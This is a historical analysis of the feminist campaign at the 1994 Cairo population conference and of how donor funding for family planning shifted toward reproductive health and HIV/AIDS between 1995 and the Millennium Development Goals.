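They also demanded changes in how donors and governments spent population money, and Corrêa and colleagues name "following the money" as one of the campaign's principles. Some reallocation was therefore a stated aim, but contraception came first on the list, and nobody in London proposed cutting it to pay for the other items.

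In March 1993 the IWHC began collecting signatures for a statement called "Women's Voices '94". Its signatories opposed all coercion, including payments for accepting contraception, and asked that women run the programmes that served them. Beyond health, they demanded equal rights in education, employment and credit. More than 2,200 people signed, but several prominent population advocates, including Sinding, declined.

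In January 1994, the IWHC used a Ford Foundation grant to hold a five-day meeting in Rio. The organisers chose about 220 women from some 700 applicants, and many of those chosen held radical views. The participants' account describes an extraordinary effort that produced consensus, but Hodgson and Watkins report more dissent. The final statement recorded that many of those present "opposed population policies as being inherently coercive", and it questioned the safety of every contraceptive except barrier methods. One participant, Nahid Toubia, recalled that the meeting took only one numerical vote, in which the majority declared that a feminist agenda should not include a population policy.

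The women nevertheless agreed to go to the remaining negotiations with a united voice and to work within the conference's rules. Their agreement mattered more than the wording of their statement, because another Women's Tent in Cairo would have made a deal with the population establishment very difficult. In addition to the statement, which was for activists, the IWHC and Harvard University published *Population Policies Reconsidered*, seventeen essays that made a similar case to the academics and officials the campaign hoped to persuade.

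### How "unmet need" changed its meaning

Demographers calculated unmet need from surveys of married women. Suppose a district has 1,000 married women. If 300 use contraception and another 200 want no child soon but use nothing, unmet need is 20%. A government that had ordered its clinics to reach 450 users could drop the order, because serving the 200 women who already want help would bring the total to 500.

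Sinding's proposal relied on this arithmetic, and under it clinic workers would have had no reason to pressure a woman who wanted another child. But it depended on women in most countries wanting clearly fewer children than they were having. In a district where most women wanted six children, serving unmet need would leave the government far from its target, and the old disagreement would return.

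Feminists were already stretching the term "unmet need". Germain's 1987 paper extended it to unmarried women, whom the surveys and many clinics left out. Family planning services could still meet that need. In April 1994 Abzug used the term far more broadly, telling delegates in New York that women had an unmet need for "power over their lives", physical security, education and economic independence, and that people also needed food, shelter and jobs.

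The governments' final text is closer to Sinding's position than to Abzug's. In paragraph 7.12 of the United Nations' *Programme of Action of the International Conference on Population and Development* (1994), they agreed to define their family-planning goals by "unmet needs for information and services". They estimated that 120 million more women would use a modern family-planning method if services and information were better and if husbands, relatives and neighbours were more supportive. This figure left out unmarried people, but the governments noted that many of them wanted services too. They promised universal access by 2015 to family planning and "related reproductive health services".

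The shared phrase made agreement easier but was less helpful for drawing up a budget, because a health ministry cannot count an unmet need for dignity the way it can count women who want contraceptives but lack them.

### Winning over the delegations

Governments negotiated the programme at three preparatory committee meetings in New York, in 1991, 1993 and 1994. At the last, which ran for three weeks in April, they widened its focus from family planning to reproductive health as a whole. *Summary report, 5–13 September 1994* (1994), from the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a service that follows UN talks, judged the chapter on women's empowerment much stronger than anyone had expected.

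Corrêa and colleagues credit an "inside-outside" strategy. Allies took seats on national delegations, where they could propose and defend wording. Other women, many from countries likely to be important in the negotiations, formed a disciplined lobby outside the delegations. They concentrated on the draft and built relationships with the chairs of the committees and of the small groups that handled the worst disputes. WEDO, which had learned the UN's procedures at Rio, taught them to the newcomers. Its director said that ten years earlier, women had not known where the points of leverage were.

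Their most important convert was Timothy Wirth, a former senator whom President Clinton had put in charge of the American preparations. Wirth was known as an environmentalist who would argue for population control. Germain and her colleagues spent about a year persuading him that family planning belonged within wider health care and that empowering women would itself lower fertility. By March 1994 he was telling a UN meeting that women's rights and well-being were "top priorities" for the administration.

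"Convert" may be too strong a word. Lasher notes in *U.S. Population Policy Since the Cairo Conference* that Wirth and other senior officials also warned, before and after Cairo, that population growth would lead to conflict over natural resources. USAID's March 1994 strategy promoted reproductive health but kept slower population growth as one of its main objectives. The Americans had added the feminists' reasons to their own, which was enough for the negotiations.

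Other population organisations moved in the same direction. Joseph Speidel, the president of Population Action International (formerly the Population Crisis Committee), spoke of a "tremendous amount of common ground" with the women's health advocates. Six weeks earlier he had complained that they "never face the issue of what to do when resources are scarce". Sinding testified to Congress in August that lowering fertility required investing in women's empowerment, especially education, as well as in reproductive health services.

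A few people objected openly. Two months before the conference, Grant (1994), a former State Department deputy assistant secretary for environment and population, predicted in *The Cairo Conference* that groups with other objectives would seriously dilute efforts to stop population growth. Most of those who shared his worry kept quiet. Hodgson and Watkins suggest this was partly because few wanted to be called sexist.

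### The fight with the Vatican

The Vatican believed Americans were shaping the agenda and pressed them directly. Pope John Paul II raised his concerns with Clinton in June 1994, and a week before the conference his spokesman accused Vice President Al Gore of supporting "abortion on demand". Gore replied in his opening speech at Cairo that the United States was not seeking an international right to abortion. Pakistan's prime minister, Benazir Bhutto, rejected abortion as a method of family planning but told delegates not to let a narrow-minded minority dictate the agenda.

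This conflict helped the new alliance. The feminists had sought official support from UNFPA from the start. Its head, Nafis Sadik, who was also running the conference, gave them only informal backing, and only late, when she saw she needed them against the Vatican. Unlike in the Reagan years, the two movements now had both a shared opponent and a common text to defend.

Abortion nearly broke up the conference. Negotiators worked out paragraph 8.25, on abortion, in all six official UN languages, while English was the official version of everything else. They agreed that no one should promote abortion as a method of family planning and that abortion should be safe where it is legal. The main committee had hoped to finish on Friday but finished on Monday evening.

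The feminists also gave up the term "sexual rights", which delegates removed in exchange for what Corrêa and colleagues count as 42 paragraphs on adolescents' health and rights. The section on adolescents' reproductive health has only eight paragraphs, so their count must include passages elsewhere. Losing the term was a smaller concession than it seems, because delegates kept much of its content in the definitions of reproductive health and rights.

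On 13 September the conference adopted the whole programme by consensus. According to the United Nations' *ICPD POA summary* (2024), 179 states took part in the negotiations. The Vatican recorded reservations, including a general one on the chapter about reproductive rights, but accepted part of the document. Lasher notes that this was the first UN population conference at which no official delegation rejected the entire document.

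The struggle also used up time and attention. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Missed Opportunities* lists the links between population, development and the environment among the subjects that suffered from the long debate on abortion. The Heritage Foundation sent people prepared to dispute that a population problem existed, but they found almost nobody to argue with. Reporters covered each clash with the Vatican and hardly noticed that the conference's original subject had become a minor one.

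### What the governments agreed

*The World Programme of Action* (Sen, 1995) called the result a new paradigm for population policy. Governments defined reproductive health as complete physical, mental and social well-being in everything to do with the reproductive system, including a "satisfying and safe sex life". They made gender equality and women's control of their own fertility "cornerstones" of population programmes. The earlier conferences had also favoured improving women's status, but at Cairo governments declared that ending discrimination against women was a prerequisite for balancing population with resources.

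In paragraph 7.12, they still regarded demographic goals as legitimate in a national development strategy, but said governments should not impose them on family planning staff as "targets or quotas for the recruitment of clients". Under this position, a planning ministry could still aim for a lower birth rate but could no longer require a nurse to deliver, for example, twenty sterilisations a month.

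The Cairo programme treated incentives more leniently than histories of the campaign suggest. Hodgson and Watkins, and Corrêa and colleagues, write as if it prohibited them. Paragraph 7.12 rules out coercion, but on incentives it notes only that most schemes had little effect on fertility and that some backfired. In paragraph 7.22, governments are only "encouraged" to put most of their efforts into education and voluntary measures rather than incentives. A government that paid some people to accept sterilisation could have claimed to comply with this wording. The chapter of principles also opens by affirming each country's sovereign right to carry out the recommendations in line with its own laws and priorities.

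The Cairo programme also supports slower population growth in more places than Hodgson and Watkins's phrase "mild neo-Malthusianism" might suggest. The passage they quote, paragraph 3.14, credits slower growth with having "bought more time" for countries to reduce poverty and protect the environment. Elsewhere, governments praised the "crucial contribution" of stabilising world population early, and they expected the programme to keep population below the UN's medium projection of 9.8 billion people in 2050. In paragraph 6.3, they set an objective to speed the demographic transition "as soon as possible" in countries whose birth and death rates conflicted with their other goals.

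The text therefore still included the demographic concern but no longer linked it to the people who deliver services. Governments treated lower fertility as a result of better health care, schooling and equality, and made no clinic or agency responsible for achieving it.

### What it was meant to cost

The budget did not match the rhetoric. Experts estimated the cost of the basic programme in developing countries and the former communist bloc. Governments put these figures into the chapter on national action, reproduced in Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Resource mobilization and allocation*.

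| Component | 2000 | 2015 | Share in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family planning | $10.2 billion | $13.8 billion | 60% |
| Other reproductive health | $5.0 billion | $6.1 billion | 29% |
| Preventing HIV/AIDS and other sexually transmitted diseases | $1.3 billion | $1.5 billion | 8% |
| Research, data and policy analysis | $0.5 billion | $0.3 billion | 3% |
| Total | $17.0 billion | $21.7 billion | 100% |

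Family planning's share would have risen slightly, to 64%, by 2015. The figure overstates the money for contraceptives, because it also covers clinics and staff that the other services would share. Even so, the plan was to spend far more on family planning than before. Lasher estimates that the world spent only $4 to $5 billion a year on all population programmes in the early 1990s.

The HIV estimate covered only prevention. *What Was Cairo?* (2004), a summary by the Population Reference Bureau, notes that the estimates also left out emergency care in childbirth, girls' schooling and the treatment of sexually transmitted infections. Governments had endorsed all of these in principle, so the full cost of what they signed was well above $17 billion.

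They expected developing countries to pay about two thirds of the basic cost and foreign donors the rest, or $5.7 billion in 2000. Donors had been paying about a quarter of a much smaller total. Several announced increases at Cairo, but most, including the United States, made no new pledge. The United States had raised its population aid by about 25% in the previous two years.

A donor that followed these estimates would have increased its family planning funding and kept it as the largest item. The later fall to about 7% departed from the Cairo budget, but the Cairo language may still have caused it by making it easier for donors to count other spending as fulfilling their promise.

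### Would the alliance last?

To answer this question, Hodgson and Watkins examined two earlier alliances that had each lasted well over a decade: one between Sanger's birth controllers and the eugenists in the 1920s, and one between the family planners and the population experts after 1945. They found that the partners in both alliances shared some basic beliefs, wanted the same demographic outcome, and gained something from each other. They then looked for these three conditions at Cairo.

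The feminists and the population experts found no shared beliefs. In the April speech in which she broadened the term "unmet need", Abzug asked whether everyone now accepted that "populationist ends are the wrong end", or whether educating girls was still just a way to get them to have fewer babies. Germain acknowledged that probably most of her constituency "really don't think it [population] is a problem". Some feminists feared that the population experts were only borrowing their vocabulary. On the other side, the demographer Charles Westoff called the conference a triumph for women's health advocates and a disappointment to many people worried about population growth.

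The common goal was, in their view, artfully constructed. Feminists accepted population stabilisation as desirable, and neo-Malthusians accepted that gender equality was the way to reach it and that each woman had the right to decide how many children to have. This agreement could last only as long as the two aims advanced together. Demographers knew of many places where fertility had fallen without much change in women's position. If that happened again, neo-Malthusians might lose interest in equality, and if equality came slowly, they might look for faster methods. A strict reading of the right to decide would also make it improper to advise a woman to have a small family.

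The feminists had not worked out the limits of that right either. They campaigned for governments to stop couples from aborting female fetuses, which interferes with reproductive choice. There are good reasons to treat sex selection differently, but Hodgson and Watkins are right that the programme does not include them.

The alliance clearly benefited the feminists, who could use clinics, agencies and budgets that the population movement had taken thirty years to build. As Germain put it, "we want to do something different with their money". Hodgson and Watkins saw few material benefits for the neo-Malthusians in return, which seems to understate their gains a little. The population movement was losing public interest, its economic arguments had weakened, and feminists were among its most vocal critics. The alliance turned some of those critics into supporters and gave the movement a justification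 that did not depend on the latest findings about growth. Hodgson and Watkins themselves suggest in a note that some members of the movement joined to protect their institutions and budgets.

They warned that donors would have to pay for the new reproductive health services while keeping family planning at its existing level. If public sympathy for the rights of women in poor countries could not support both, they wrote, "funds available for family planning may actually decline". They quoted a donor who privately doubted that the US Congress would ever care about the reproductive health of women in Bangladesh. They also warned that neo-Malthusians, having allied themselves with feminists, would suffer whenever opponents of abortion gained power. By 1997, abortion opponents in Congress had already cut American population aid.

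The three-condition test is a useful checklist, but it is based on two alliances, both American and successful, so it cannot show that an alliance without these conditions must fail. Hodgson and Watkins did not claim that it could. They thought the Cairo alliance was fragile but saw one way it might survive. Many Southern officials still wanted lower birth rates. If these officials found that donors would pay for family planning as "reproductive health" and for AIDS prevention as "sexual health", they would have a practical reason to support the Cairo programme, whatever they thought of its principles.

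## Population money after Cairo, 1995–2007

In 2005 donors gave more than their share under the Cairo budget for the first time. Most of the money was for AIDS, and family planning received fewer dollars than in 1995.

Each year UNFPA and a Dutch demographic institute surveyed donor governments, UN agencies, foundations and large charities, asking them to divide their population spending among the four headings of the Cairo budget. The amounts below, in millions of current dollars, are from UNFPA's *Financing the ICPD Programme of Action* (ICPD is the conference's official abbreviation). The totals and shares are calculated from those amounts.

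| Year | Family planning | Reproductive health | HIV/AIDS and other STDs | Research and data | Total | Family planning share | HIV/AIDS share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 723 | 237 | 118 | 237 | 1,315 | 55% | 9% |
| 1996 | 559 | 499 | 242 | 212 | 1,512 | 37% | 16% |
| 1997 | 653 | 441 | 294 | 245 | 1,633 | 40% | 18% |
| 1998 | 723 | 370 | 336 | 252 | 1,681 | 43% | 20% |
| 1999 | 612 | 497 | 381 | 182 | 1,672 | 37% | 23% |
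| 2000 | 518 | 516 | 575 | 163 | 1,772 | 29% | 32% |
| 2001 | 605 | 492 | 794 | 156 | 2,047 | 30% | 39% |
| 2002 | 725 | 782 | 1,339 | 316 | 3,162 | 23% | 42% |
| 2003 | 405 | 1,091 | 1,862 | 489 | 3,847 | 11% | 48% |
| 2004 | 445 | 1,037 | 2,755 | 576 | 4,813 | 9% | 57% |
| 2005 | 501 | 1,147 | 4,888 | 279 | 6,815 | 7% | 72% |

Annual spending grew by $5.5 billion over the decade. HIV/AIDS accounted for $4.77 billion of that, or 87%. Reproductive health gained $910 million, research gained $42 million, and family planning lost $222 million.

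That loss is 31% before inflation. American consumer prices rose by about 28% over the same years, so the real fall was closer to 46%. But the fall in dollars explains little of the fall in share. The growth in HIV money alone would have cut family planning from 55% of the total to 12%, even if every other category had stayed at its 1995 level. If HIV money had not grown, family planning would still have fallen to about a quarter of the 2005 total, because reproductive health had overtaken it.

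### Meeting the target

UNFPA put all donor assistance in 2005 at $7.4 billion. This is more than the table's total because it includes development bank loans and because money is not always spent in the year donors give it. Governments at Cairo had asked donors for $6.1 billion by that year. The 2005 figure was a substantial recovery from 2000, when donors gave only 46% of what the Cairo budget required.

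Donors also did less well than they appeared to. *What Drives Donor Funding in Population Assistance Programs?* (van Dalen and Reuser, 2005) points out that the Cairo estimates were in 1993 prices. Adjusted for American inflation, the 2005 target comes to about $8.2 billion, and donors missed it.

The division of spending among programs was even further from the Cairo plan. It budgeted $1.4 billion from all sources for preventing HIV and other sexually transmitted diseases in 2005 (Pawliczko, 2006, *Statement on the Report of the Secretary-General*). Donors alone spent $4.9 billion in that category. If their agreed one-third share applied equally to the rest of the budget, they should have spent about $5.7 billion on family planning, reproductive health and research, but they spent $1.9 billion. Because the target was a single sum, AIDS money could make up for a shortfall in everything else.

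UNFPA estimated that donors gave $8.1 billion in 2006 and $9.8 billion in 2007. Family planning spending reached its lowest point in 2006 and then began to recover, according to the United Nations' *Flow of financial resources* (2011). UNFPA projected $382 million for family planning in 2007, but such projections deserve little weight. An earlier edition of UNFPA's *Financing the ICPD Programme of Action* had projected $174 million for 2005, about a third of the amount UNFPA later recorded. Part of the gap is probably due to general contributions, which the projections did not assign to any spending category.

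### Problems with the count

Starting with its 1999 questionnaires, the survey included HIV treatment and care, which the Cairo budget had left out. It did so partly because donors could no longer report prevention separately. Some of the growth in the HIV column therefore reflects this wider definition, but the published totals do not show how much.

The often-quoted starting point of 55% for family planning's share is also doubtful, because it comes from 1995, the weakest year in the series. Van Dalen and Reuser, who worked with the survey's data, begin their own study in 1996 because the four categories were not collected consistently before then. Between 1995 and 1996, funding for reproductive health more than doubled while funding for family planning fell by $164 million. Some donors were probably just learning to use a new heading. Measured from 1996, family planning's share fell from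 37% to 7%, and its funding fell by 10% before adjusting for inflation.

UNFPA's amounts for 1995 to 1998 also match whole percentages of each year's total almost exactly. UNFPA appears to have calculated the amounts from rounded percentages, so each could be off by several million dollars.

Exchange rates distort the dollar figures somewhat. Seven donor countries' aid fell in dollars in 2000, but four of them had raised it in their own currencies, according to the United Nations' *The flow of financial resources* (2002). The weaker dollar after 2002 made European aid look larger.

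None of this undermines the main finding about AIDS, which is far too large to be an accounting error. The accounting matters more for family planning, where the whole change over ten years is $222 million.

### The American cut of 1996

Two months after Cairo, Republicans won both houses of the US Congress. In the fiscal year 1996 budget, Congress cut USAID's family planning appropriation by 35%, from $545 million to $356 million, according to *Foreign Assistance* (1997), an audit by the GAO, Congress's investigative agency.

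Other sources give different figures for the year before the cut. The Guttmacher Institute, which researches reproductive health and supports access to it, gives $542 million, which is only trivially different. Lasher's figure of nearly $580 million is larger because it includes the American contribution to UNFPA, which would account for the gap of roughly $35 million. Annual appropriations fell sharply once and then leveled off, at $385 million in 1997 and about the same amount for several years after that. Lasher instead describes a steady decline through the rest of the Clinton years.

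Congress delayed the money as well as cutting it. USAID could not use any of its 1996 appropriation until July, nine months into the fiscal year, and then received it in monthly instalments of at most 6.7%. By the end of September it had received about $71 million. Monthly instalments continued in some form until fiscal year 2000. Administering them in 1996 cost $1.5 million and took some of the working time of up to 143 people.

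The Guttmacher Institute says the cut was meant to punish the programme and press its supporters into accepting the Mexico City policy, which Clinton had dropped. The dispute over that policy began ten years before the Cairo programme, and the new majority in Congress explains the timing of the cut much better than Cairo's change of language does.

The American cut of $189 million is a poor match for the fall of $164 million in UNFPA's series between 1995 and 1996. USAID had expected cuts and had a large "pipeline" of money committed to projects but not yet spent, which it ran down from $745 million to $414 million in a year. GAO found that USAID dropped no countries and cancelled no contracts. It protected contraceptive supplies and clinics, and cut research, training and publications. Some services still suffered. The mission in Mozambique reduced its stock of contraceptives, and the one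 in Nepal could not go ahead with a new family planning and maternal health centre.

By 1998 the worldwide figure was $723 million, the same as in 1995, although the American appropriation was still almost a third below its peak. The 1996 dip was probably due in part to American money arriving late, and other donors had also increased their spending. But inflation had made the same sum worth less, and the United States no longer provided the growth in funding that it had for thirty years.

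In 2000 the Guttmacher Institute and three other organisations estimated that if the lost $169 million a year were restored, 11.7 million more couples would use modern contraception and 4.3 million fewer women would have an unintended pregnancy each year. These are advocates' figures, and they assume, perhaps optimistically, that the cost per user would stay the same as programmes expanded. Even half that effect would be large for the price.

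### The $320 million that moved in 2003

In 2002, eight years after Cairo, donors reported $725 million for family planning, slightly more than in 1995 but about 15% less after inflation. Any claim of a collapse depends on the figures for later years.

In 2003 the figure dropped by $320 million while reproductive health funding rose by $309 million, so the two categories together fell by only $11 million. *How Donor Countries Fall Short of Meeting RH Needs*, a factsheet from PAI (formerly Population Action International), combines them and finds a real increase of 20% between 1996 and 2003.

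A real cut of $320 million could only have come from a large donor. The United States supplied 77% of the money that donor countries assigned specifically to family planning between 1996 and 2002, by van Dalen and Reuser's count. But the American appropriation had recovered to around $450 million under President George W. Bush, according to Lasher, so Congress did not make the cut. The other donor countries could not have made it either, because together they had assigned perhaps $90 million to family planning in 2002.

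The rest of the $725 million came from foundations and from organisations such as UNFPA and the IPPF, which received general contributions and divided them among the headings. Some of these bodies may really have cut their family planning work, but their figures also depended heavily on how staff classified a clinic that offered contraception, antenatal care and treatment for infections in the same room.

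UNFPA warned about this in general terms in its reports. In 2002 the United Nations noted that many donors recorded family planning together with reproductive health, and that separating the two was getting harder as services merged. By 2011 it had repeated the warning and added that some aid now went into pooled health budgets. Neither passage is about the 2003 switch, so reclassification remains an inference.

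UNFPA projected that in 2005 the United States would give $87 million to family planning, $155 million to reproductive health and $187 million to research. The total, about $430 million, was close to what Congress was voting for family planning and reproductive health. The projections for 2007 were $258 million for family planning and only $63 million for reproductive health. No change in the appropriation could explain why family planning tripled while reproductive health fell by more than half.

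Other donors had almost stopped using the old heading of family planning. The UNFPA projections for 2007 list no family planning money for ten of the 23 donors. Britain is one of the ten, with $80 million listed for reproductive health. Some of the British money very likely bought contraceptives.

This looks mostly like relabelling. It is unknown how much of the old work continued under the new name, because the survey had no question about how much reproductive health money paid for contraception.

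### Did AIDS take the money?

The number of people living with HIV rose from an estimated 14 million in 1994 to almost 40 million in 2004, as Pawliczko told the UN's population commission. Nobody drafting the Cairo budget had foreseen this. The largest response came from the United States, through the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief. By UNFPA's count, American population assistance rose from $603 million in 1999 to $3 billion in 2005.

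UN officials worried about the shift in funding towards AIDS. Farah (2005), in *Statement on the Report of the Secretary-General*, warned that it "might be at the expense of other population activities". *Reproductive health aid*, a study of the same survey data, is more definite. It finds that aid was overwhelmingly concentrated on AIDS at the expense of family planning, and attributes this partly to the influence of one donor, the United States.

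Total spending grew fivefold, so most AIDS money cannot have come out of family planning budgets. Even if all $222 million that family planning lost had gone to AIDS, it would have covered less than 5% of the increase. More plausibly, AIDS spending absorbed the growth that family planning might otherwise have had. Donors spent $518 million on family planning in 2000, while the Cairo estimates implied they would spend about $3.4 billion, a third of the $10.2 billion family planning budget.

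A comparison with other kinds of health aid casts some doubt on even this version. The Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, reports Jeremy Shiffman's analysis of what donors committed to health between 1992–93 and 2003–05. AIDS rose from about 5% of the total to about 30%, but the total quadrupled after inflation, from $2.7 billion to $11.1 billion, so health aid for everything except AIDS roughly tripled. Support for other infectious diseases and for health systems grew, and population was the only one of Shiffman's categories that shrank.

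Malaria and tuberculosis did not suffer as they should have if AIDS had simply used up donors' money and attention, so something about family planning made it less able to share in the growth. The comparison is rough because Shiffman's data record promises rather than spending, and his "population" category does not match UNFPA's. It is still the best evidence that the epidemic alone does not explain why family planning fell behind.

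Family planning also faced competition for staff and clinics, which budget tables do not show. In 1997 the American mission in Kenya told GAO that if restrictions continued, it might delay family planning work and concentrate on sexually transmitted diseases. Experienced family planning managers moved to AIDS programmes, and young people who might once have gone into family planning went straight into AIDS work.

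### What moved the donors

Statistical studies of donors have either struggled to find any effect of Cairo or found opposite effects. Van Dalen (2006), in *Who carries the Burden of Reproductive Health and AIDS Programs?*, used data on 21 rich countries from 1983 to 2002. He estimated how much each would give based on its income, religion, size of government and other traits, and found that giving rose from 1995 onwards. His coefficient of 0.48 on a logarithmic scale means that countries gave about 60% more than those traits would predict (e^0.48 ≈ 1.6). He cautions that part of the increase only reflects a broader definition of population assistance, which took effect in 1994.

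Yet van Dalen (2008), in *Designing Global Collective Action in Population and HIV/AIDS Programs, 1983-2002*, concludes from data on the same period that "generosity dropped substantially after 1994". This is difficult to reconcile with the earlier result, which fits the raw numbers better. According to the United Nations, donor countries gave $42 per million dollars of national income in 1993 and $66 in 2000. The later result must depend on some adjustment, perhaps for the broader definition. Until that is clear, the fall in generosity is weak evidence against Cairo. Both papers also combine family planning with AIDS, so neither can show whether spending on one displaced spending on the other.

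In the 2006 paper, Van Dalen also looked for signs that governments raise their aid in the year of a population conference and let it fall afterwards, and found none. He found no effect of the Mexico City policy on total funding either, though he notes that donors could have changed what they paid for without changing how much they gave.

Van Dalen and Reuser's study separates funding for AIDS, reproductive health and family planning from 1996 to 2002. Countries that gave more foreign aid relative to their income also gave almost proportionally more for AIDS, somewhat more for reproductive health, and no more for family planning. Van Dalen and Reuser suggest that religion may be part of the reason, since countries with a large Catholic population gave much less to family planning. Seven years of data are too few to show what changed over time, but the result suggests that by the late 1990s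 family planning had become a special interest of a few donors, above all the United States, and that a general rise in aid would do little to increase its funding.

Over a longer period, Schindlmayr (2004), in *Explicating donor trends for population assistance*, attributes most changes in funding to four factors:

- the link between population assistance and foreign aid as a whole
- the part that alarmists played in public debate
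- individuals in positions of power within donor governments
- the UN population conferences held every ten years

The first explanation fits the 1990s quite well, because total foreign aid was lower in 2000 than in 1993 and there was little growth to share. It fits the following years badly, because foreign aid then grew and funding for family planning did not. Van Dalen's test is evidence against the conferences as a cause, at least of short bursts of giving. The loss of the alarmists is the most interesting of the four explanations for judging Cairo. Predictions of famine had failed and birth rates were falling well before 1994, but the Cairo programme also gave people who still worried about population growth less alarming language.

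Insiders described the same change. For *Dilemma of Past Success*, Blanc and Tsui (2005) interviewed 27 programme managers, donor staff and researchers, most of them with at least twenty years in the field, and held discussions with 12 younger professionals from developing countries. They told PRB (2005) that they were surprised by how much people agreed on why family planning had lost visibility. Their informants named a weaker sense of urgency about population growth, competition from other causes, growing political conservatism, especially in the United States, and poor leadership.

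They mentioned AIDS most often as a competitor. They also mentioned poverty reduction, and the UN's development goals of 2000 had left out reproductive health. Many thought Cairo's new message was too diffuse to hold donors' attention. "When reproductive health becomes too big, family planning gets lost," one said, adding that donors found the result hard to see and manage.

These opinions were given after the event by people whose field was losing money, and they cannot show what a Swedish minister or a US congressman would have done if the words had been different. They are better evidence about the field itself, where staff had become careful about saying "family planning" and even "reproductive health". Some did not think the decline was a problem, because they believed the movement had largely done its job and women would keep using contraception whatever happened to the programmes.

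### Cairo's part in it

Sinding, who had proposed unmet need as common ground in 1992, came to think that Cairo had unintentionally caused the retrenchment in family planning. His view deserves attention because he had wanted the compromise to work. He argued that politicians could understand population growth as a single problem with an obvious remedy, whereas reproductive health was a long list of services, which raised the cost, made the purpose less clear and left no one responsible for defending the contraceptive budget.

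Several facts count against blaming the Cairo programme for the decline in family planning money. Family planning was the largest item in the Cairo budget, so a donor that cut it was disregarding that budget. The one large cut that can be clearly dated and attributed was made by a new US Congress that was fighting about abortion, as earlier Congresses had in the 1980s. Family planning funding, not adjusted for inflation, was as high in 2002 as in 1995, which is a long delay if the 1994 wording caused the decline. The AIDS epidemic would also have required billions of dollars whatever delegates had called their programme.

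If the UN had counted family planning separately from HIV, as USAID more or less did, the record would show a budget that lagged inflation until 2002, followed by a confusing drop in 2003. That would still be disappointing, but much less dramatic than a fall from 55% to 7%.

AIDS therefore accounts for most of the fall in family planning's share, while the fall in dollars came mainly from reclassification and, in the earlier years, from Congress. As a rough check, if all of the $309 million that appeared under reproductive health in 2003 was relabelled family planning money and stayed in that category, adding it back would raise the 2005 family planning figure to about $810 million. That is more than in 1995 in nominal terms, but about 13% less after adjusting for inflation.

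The reframing probably mattered most for a third loss, the funding increase that never came. Sinding has a point here, because funding for other health causes grew alongside AIDS funding while family planning funding did not, and AIDS alone cannot explain the difference. Falling birth rates had removed much of the old urgency, and the Cairo programme did not persuade finance ministries that its own goals were urgent. These two influences arrived together, and no study has separated their effects. Donors lost interest even though the need remained. The Guttmacher Institute reported in 2000 that unmet need was falling or levelling off in Asia and Latin America but still rising in sub-Saharan Africa.

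A comparison between donors suggests that keeping the family planning label may have helped protect its funding. The European governments that adopted the language of reproductive health reported almost nothing for family planning by 2007. The United States continued to fund it by name despite political fights every year, and UNFPA expected the country to supply 84% of what donor countries gave under that heading. Although opponents could try to cut a named budget line, supporters in Congress could also defend it, and under Bush they regularly won more for it than the president had requested.

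## From the Millennium Development Goals to the aid cuts of 2025

At Cairo, governments promised reproductive health care for everyone by 2015. In September 2000 their leaders adopted the UN's Millennium Declaration, which also set aims for 2015 but omitted this promise. UN officials then condensed the declaration into eight Millennium Development Goals (MDGs), which became the main reference point for foreign aid. The goals covered poverty, schooling, HIV/AIDS and deaths in childbirth, but not reproductive health.

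### How the goal disappeared

In 1996 the OECD, an organisation of rich countries, published an earlier, short list of development goals, partly to revive support for shrinking aid budgets. One goal was access to reproductive health services for all by 2015. Yamin and Boulanger (2013), in *From Transforming Power to Counting Numbers*, find only two significant differences between that list and the UN's Millennium Development Goals. The UN added a goal on global partnership and dropped the one on reproductive health.

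Hulme's *Reproductive Health and the Millennium Development Goals* (2009) attributes the loss to an "unholy alliance" of the Holy See and a few conservative Muslim governments. Yamin and Boulanger add the rise of the Christian right in the United States and a change of leadership at UNFPA, where Nafis Sadik had championed the Cairo programme. These opponents had already shown their strength at the programme's five-year review in 1999, where its supporters won only a reaffirmation of the 1994 wording.

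Supporters of the Cairo agenda also paid little attention to the Millennium Summit. WEDO had taught other women's groups the UN's procedures before Cairo. Its director, June Zeitlin, told the journalist Barbara Crossette that those groups were "not active at all" before the summit. They were exhausted after a review of the 1995 women's conference in Beijing, and few expected the summit to matter. The interview appears in Crossette (2005), *Reproductive Health and the Millennium Development Goals*, part of a series for the Hewlett Foundation, which had also funded the Cairo campaign.

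The reproductive health goal had one more chance of inclusion in June 2001, when experts from UN agencies, the World Bank and the OECD met in New York to work out the Millennium Development Goals. The International Women's Health Coalition heard that nobody at the meeting defended it, although UNFPA took part. The Coalition, an advocacy group that had led the Cairo campaign, gave this second-hand account in a statement reproduced in WLUML's *UN* (2001). The statement also lists the reasons people gave for the omission: the Millennium Declaration had not mentioned the goal, conservative Muslim states would not accept it, nobody could measure it, and separate indicators for contraceptive use, maternal deaths and HIV could stand in for it.

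The coalition replied that governments had agreed in 1999 to measure it by counting the clinics that offered a full range of services. That was a reasonable answer, especially since officials chose a worse measure instead. The only remaining goal on the subject was to cut the maternal mortality ratio, the number of maternal deaths per 100,000 live births, by three quarters from its 1990 level. Many poor countries do not register deaths reliably, so statisticians have to model the ratio. Yamin and Boulanger cite an estimate of 1,957 for Afghanistan in 2000, with a plausible range from 729 to 4,356.

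### What the omission did to budgets

A list of goals affects spending when officials ask how each project contributes to it. Hulme gives an example in a longer history, *The Millennium Development Goals (MDGs)*. Clare Short, who became Britain's development minister in 1997, adopted the OECD list as her department's framework. Her staff had to justify whatever they funded by its contribution to the goals, and they asked everyone they dealt with how their work contributed. Hulme, who worked with them regularly, found the constant question irritating but was impressed by how fast the staff absorbed it.

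The manager of a contraceptive project could easily justify it under the 1996 list, but under the UN list had to argue that contraception reduces maternal deaths. It does, but the chosen ratio, maternal deaths per 100,000 births, hides much of the benefit. Suppose a district has 100,000 births and 500 maternal deaths a year. If contraception prevents 20,000 pregnancies of average risk, births fall to 80,000 and deaths to 400. The ratio is still 500 per 100,000, even though 100 fewer women die.

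Aid for what the OECD calls reproductive health, mostly care in pregnancy and childbirth, rose from $305 million in 2003 to $863 million in 2010, while aid for family planning appears to have fallen for part of that period. In *Donor funding for family planning*, Grollman, Cavallaro and colleagues (2018) examined donors' project records and found $402 million for family planning in 2003 and about $300 million a year in 2006 and 2007, in 2013 dollars.

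The same records allow a better test of whether the list influenced donors. From 2005 to 2013, family planning received 4–6% of all aid for reproductive, maternal, newborn and child health, and its share hardly changed after the UN added a reproductive health target. If the list had controlled how donors divided this aid, the share should have risen.

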